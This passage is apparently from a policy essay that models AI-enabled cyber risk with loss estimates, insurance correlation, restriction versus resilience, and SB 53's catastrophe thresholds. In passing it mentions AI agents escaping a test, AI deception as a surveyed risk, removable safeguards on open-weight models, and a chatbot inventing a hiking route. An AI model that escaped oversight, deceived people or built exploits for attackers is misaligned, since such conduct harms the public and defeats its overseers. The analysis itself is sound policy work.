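Analysts can build the estimate up from its parts instead of inventing a figure such as 1%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* multiplies four parts: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. Experts estimate each part for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and again for attackers whose AI model reaches a given score on a hacking test. Each estimate includes a most likely value and a range. A computer repeatedly draws a value from every range and multiplies the values, which produces a spread of possible losses.

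Suppose that 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, that each attack has five steps, and that each successful attack does $2 million of damage (all invented numbers). If each step has a 60% chance of working, 7.8% of attacks succeed and the yearly damage is about $156 million. If AI raises the chance to 70% a step, 16.8% succeed and the damage more than doubles, to about $336 million.

The same multiplication means that small errors can change the answer a lot. If the experts think AI raises the chance of success at each step only to 62%, the extra damage is about $28 million instead of $180 million. The other inputs add their own errors. If each of the four inputs could be between a third and three times its best estimate, and the errors are independent, the comparable range for the total is between a ninth and nine times its best estimate. For attackers with a 70% chance at each step,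 that range is $37 million to $3 billion a year.

The results are also hard to check, because few recorded losses can be traced directly to AI. Few experts know both AI and cybercrime, so the methodology explores using language models as additional estimators. As with Carlsmith's premises, separating the inputs at least shows where people disagree. Testing a model can help settle disagreements about how much AI helps criminals, but not about the number of criminals.

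### When everyone fails at once

Average losses from ordinary crime are a poor guide to the worst case, because so many organisations rely on the same software. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will very rarely have more than 20. If all the losses would come from one shared flaw that hits every company at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of $10 billion in claims and a 99% chance of none.

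Insurers exclude part of the risk from cyberattacks. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has warned that losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb, and it does not cover severe attacks backed by states. Victims or governments would have to bear any losses that insurance doesn't cover.

Anthropic estimates that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate covers severity but not probability, so the break-even rule is useful here. The world economy produces roughly $10 trillion a month, so an attack that cut output by a tenth for a month would cost about $1 trillion. If a six-month restriction costs $2 billion more in lost defence and refused work than it saves in ordinary crime, it breaks even if it lowers the chance of such an attack by 0.2 percentage points. If the attack would cost $10 trillion,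 0.02 points is enough.

These changes in probability are much larger than the one in ten million that was enough when the disaster was extinction. We can at least imagine evidence about them, such as how often flaws in widely used software have stopped hospitals or banks. But the cybersecurity profession has no tradition of modelling catastrophes, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, so neither supporters nor critics of the restrictions have a good estimate to start from.

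### A lead of a few months

In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards once its weights are public. It also reports that more than 70 companies urged policymakers in July not to ban open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

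Restricting one model therefore only delays the danger by months, unless defenders use the time to make permanent repairs. Suppose that once attackers have such a model, there is a 1% chance a year of the $1 trillion attack. A six-month delay would prevent $5 billion in expected losses. If defenders also used those six months to fix enough flaws to cut the later risk by a fifth, that would prevent another $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over ten years, four times as much as the delay itself.

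AI models can now find flaws quickly, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is checking them, telling the people who maintain the software, and getting them fixed. CyberScoop reported that users of Claude Security, a product based on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that rate, fixing 10,000 would take a little over three months, which is within the institute's estimate of the lead. The comparison is rough because these flaws may have been easier to fix than the ones Mythos found, and a fix doesn't protect users until they install it.

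Defenders would need a head start with each new model, because it may find flaws that earlier models missed. Developers had already checked Firefox with several generations of leading models when GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high in severity. OpenAI's researchers also used the model to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla has fixed many of the 81 Firefox flaws, so defenders benefited from seeing the model first.

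### Resilience instead of restriction

Although Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of extinction risk, they take catastrophic cyber risk seriously. They wrote in October 2026 that society invests far too little in guarding against it, and already did before AI became good at hacking. They think a chain of failures could take down most of the internet for a long time. Markets keep everyday losses manageable, but they are bad at pricing rare disasters and harm to third parties.

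They recommend resilience, as they did in 2025, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks. For cybersecurity this could mean faster repairs, tested backups, and power and payment systems that can run when the internet is down. Such measures help against criminals, hostile states, AI agents that escape from a test, and ordinary faults, and they keep working after open-weight models catch up. Restricting access to a model helps only against people who would misuse it and can't get an equally good one elsewhere.

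Spending on resilience can therefore be justified with fewer assumptions. A programme that costs $5 billion a year would pay for itself by cutting ordinary cybercrime by 1%, even if there were no chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative to support defenders of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The initiative would pay for itself by preventing 0.2% of one year's cybercrime.

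But resilience may come too slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance and two other security bodies concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers with AI can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them, according to CyberScoop. Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison with pandemics is discouraging too. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended better preparation since 2009, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations, though one report put the cost at $1 to $2 per person a year for most countries. If governments wouldn't pay for this even after Covid-19, they may not act on warnings about an internet failure that has never happened.

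This is a good argument for restricting a model for a few months but a weak one for relying on the restriction, because attackers who get a similar model will find the same flaws if nobody has repaired them. Project Glasswing combined restriction with repair by keeping Mythos from the public while maintainers used it. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Credits mostly help people find flaws, but volunteers who maintain free software also need time and money to fix them. In June Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the repairs installed, the stages at which defenders with a lead of a few months are most likely to run out of time.

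## California's SB 53: what the law counts as a catastrophe

OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber features under its own rules. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, gives such rules some legal force. Frontier model developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise them for breaking it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that the penalty applies only when a developer fails to follow its own framework, not when it falls short of a standard shared by all companies. A company that makes vague promises therefore runs less legal risk than one that makes strict ones. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) adds that the company chooses the tests, defines harmful behaviour and publishes its framework without outside confirmation.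 SB 1047, the California bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would eventually have required outside auditors, according to *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion article that wrongly calls both laws proposals, says both include safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and penalties. It criticizes the California law because companies have 15 days to report a catastrophe and no public body can then act on the report. A federal bill, the Frontier Act, would go further by letting the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations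 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if AI could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. At the $10 million per life used earlier, 51 deaths are equivalent to $510 million in damage, so the law's threshold for deaths is about half its threshold for property damage. The table applies these figures to four invented cases.

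| What happens in one year | Total harm | Could it count as catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|
| One attack on a power grid seriously injures 60 people | 60 injuries | Yes, if AI materially contributed |
| One attack on a factory destroys $900 million of property | $900 million | No |
| Fraudsters take $200,000 from each of 10,000 people in separate scams | $2 billion | No |
| Bad medical advice contributes to 300 separate deaths | 300 deaths | No |

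In total, the frauds cost twice the damage limit and the deaths are six times the casualty limit, but no single incident is large enough to exceed either limit. Whether harm qualifies as a catastrophe could therefore depend on what counts as one incident. If a faulty update made a chatbot give 10,000 people the same dangerous advice, lawyers could argue that this was one incident or 10,000.

Harm far below the limit can still be terrible. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had heavily used a role-playing chatbot made by Character.ai and died by suicide. In January 2026, Google and Character.ai agreed to settle her wrongful-death lawsuit, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* describes an Anthropic-backed draft federal bill with the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion, and interprets them as permission for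 a model to kill up to 50 people at a time.

This criticism is unfair to SB 53, because other laws still apply below its limits. Garcia could sue over one death, and the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Zeteo's criticism of the draft bill is stronger. It says regulators would block a release only if the expected harm exceeded the limits. If regulators had no other power to act, they would have to allow a model that they expected to kill 40 people in one accident.

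A good reason to treat enormous disasters separately is that the threat of lawsuits gives companies too little incentive to prevent them. A company can compensate one family, but it couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. This argument is weaker near SB 53's thresholds, since airlines and their insurers already pay for crashes that kill more than 50 people.

### From one incident to a yearly total

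Anterola and colleagues wanted thresholds that were the same for every company and that outsiders could check. For deliberate misuse, they estimate expected harm using the same kind of multiplication as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and separate the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds.

Their figures for stolen passwords and accounts show how this works. Without AI, criminals make 80 million attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion in losses. AI adds 16 million attempts, a fifth more, and 12% of these succeed, which adds $19.2 billion in losses.

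Ten calculations of this kind give a baseline of $500 billion in harm a year. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add an estimated $67.9 billion if it were publicly available. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have under public release. The table shows how the estimate changes with the form of release.

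| Who can use the model | Harm added by AI per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with weights to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Approved users only | $0.32 billion |
| Only people inside the company | Under $0.01 billion |

The differences between the rows are guesses. For example, Anterola and colleagues assume that approving users cuts exposure to the least skilled criminals by a factor of 1,000, but they have no measurements of how well real checks work. They also chose the attack figures to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

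The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, which would lower the result. It also leaves out AI's help with attacks criminals would have attempted anyway, which would raise it. If 12% of the original 80 million password attacks succeeded too, AI would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

A more basic problem is that the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, while SB 53 concerns single incidents. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. Nearly three-quarters of their total comes from common crimes such as password theft and email fraud, and each such crime costs far less than $1 billion.

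Under the same assumptions, only two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion per incident on average: disrupting critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and compromising systems on a national scale ($10 billion). AI adds about 0.0026 such successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years. Attacks through software suppliers cost $500 million on average, and AI adds 0.35 of those a year. If a tenth of them exceeded $1 billion, AI would add an incident of that size about every 27 years. The same model could therefore add $67.9 billion of crime a year and still rarely cause anything that SB 53 counts as a catastrophe.

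Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for hacking that doesn't depend on these sums. A model reaches it by completing the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack at least once, in a fixed number of attempts with a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 both reached it, while the models tested before them never completed the attack. But by the paper's own figures, a model that always failed would already add $49.9 billion of harm a year, so the test detects a new ability rather than the point at which added harm passes $1 billion.

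They set no numerical threshold for biology, where past attacks are too rare to provide a baseline and no standard test covers the whole path from planning an attack to carrying it out. They also point out that a threshold designed for mass-casualty disasters would miss far smaller attacks that SB 53 covers.

Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for AI that speeds up AI research on the rate of progress, not on deaths or dollars, because nobody can yet model how faster research would lead to harm. A company reaches the threshold if AI makes its models improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. That produces a year of extra progress, the same as doubling the speed for a year. In the 134 days before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models improved about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, for about seven months of extra progress.

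### Which risks experts expect to become catastrophic

SB 53's limits leave out harm that builds up slowly, yet many experts think some of it could become catastrophic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks over the next five years, and each expert estimated the severity only of risks in their own field. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy.

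The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for the five risks that the experts rated most severe overall.

| Risk | If companies and governments carry on as before | If they take practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
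| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Developers racing one another | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The figures for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with practical measures. Neither harm would normally come from a single incident, so a law like SB 53 could work perfectly without reducing either. Experts who fear these harms are closer to Kasirzadeh's view of gradual collapse than to the idea of one decisive disaster.

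Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The risks also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both of the top two rows. Adding the 24 probabilities would count some disasters more than once.

The $100 billion threshold may partly explain why the figures are so high. A million deaths, valued earlier at $10 trillion, are worth a hundred times as much, so a risk can count as "catastrophic" much more easily through financial losses than through deaths. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and an expert adds up losses over five years, AI would need to raise them by only 4% to add $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

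### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out everyday harms

Critics have complained for years that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. In 2023 Scientific American published a version of this argument that cited wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* repeated it after the alarms of autumn 2026.

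*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

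Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

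Their case rests mostly on examples, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while concern about extinction rose. This suggests that talk of extinction didn't greatly distract people from present harms, though interest in those harms might have grown faster without it.

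Public attention can grow to cover both kinds of danger, but legislators' time is more limited. In mid-September 2026, the US House had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN. Any time its members spent that week on a "kill switch" for advanced AI left less for fraud or deepfakes.

So far, though, legislators have paid attention to present harms. Ambrose (2026) reports in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. In April, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) described the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, as the AI bill most likely to become federal law. The Take It Down Act was already law, while the measures against catastrophe on WLRN's list were still bills or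 plans. Truthout itself says that panic over AI produced little legislation, so it is hard to argue that laws about catastrophe have displaced others.

The number of bills is only a rough guide to effort, because introducing a bill takes much less work than passing one. More attention also doesn't guarantee better protection. Ambrose thinks many of the chatbot bills would do little for children because they copy age checks and bans that failed on social media. The trade-off may be sharper in budgets than in speeches, since an agency that hires ten specialists in biological weapons can't spend that money on fraud investigators.

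Everyday harms also need to be compared with what would have happened without AI. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* describes a 16-year-old who used Claude to plan a way down a mountain near Vancouver. The route did not exist, and the rescue took three hours. But the hiker was alone and had no outdoor climbing experience, and rescuers already called the mountain "Widowmaker", so the trip might have gone wrong with a paper map too.

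Suppose that six of every 1,000 beginners who plan a hike with a chatbot need rescuing, compared with nine of every 1,000 who use maps and websites. The chatbot then plays a part in six rescues, but there are three fewer than without it. If the figures were reversed, it would add three. You can't tell from one rescue whether the chatbot increases or reduces the total. Even if it reduces the total, it may be worth fixing, because the company could perhaps prevent some of the remaining six rescues cheaply.

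### Costs and enforcement

Developers of frontier models bear the direct costs of SB 53 because they run the tests, write the frameworks and report the incidents. Suppose this costs the industry $50 million a year (an invented figure) and prevents no ordinary harm. If the law only prevented incidents that cost $1 billion, it would have to lower the yearly chance of one by five percentage points to be worthwhile. If it prevented a disaster that killed a million people, lowering the yearly chance by one in 200,000 would be enough. The law could therefore be worth its cost mainly because of disasters much larger than the smallest ones it covers.

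There is little sign of enforcement so far. AI Central reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in autumn 2026 but doesn't say under which law, so the subpoena may be unrelated to SB 53.

The reports companies must file may be useful even if the state never penalises anyone. Anterola and colleagues hope such reports will replace some of the guesses in their estimates. But if companies report only catastrophes, regulators will learn little about the ordinary fraud that makes up most of the estimated harm.
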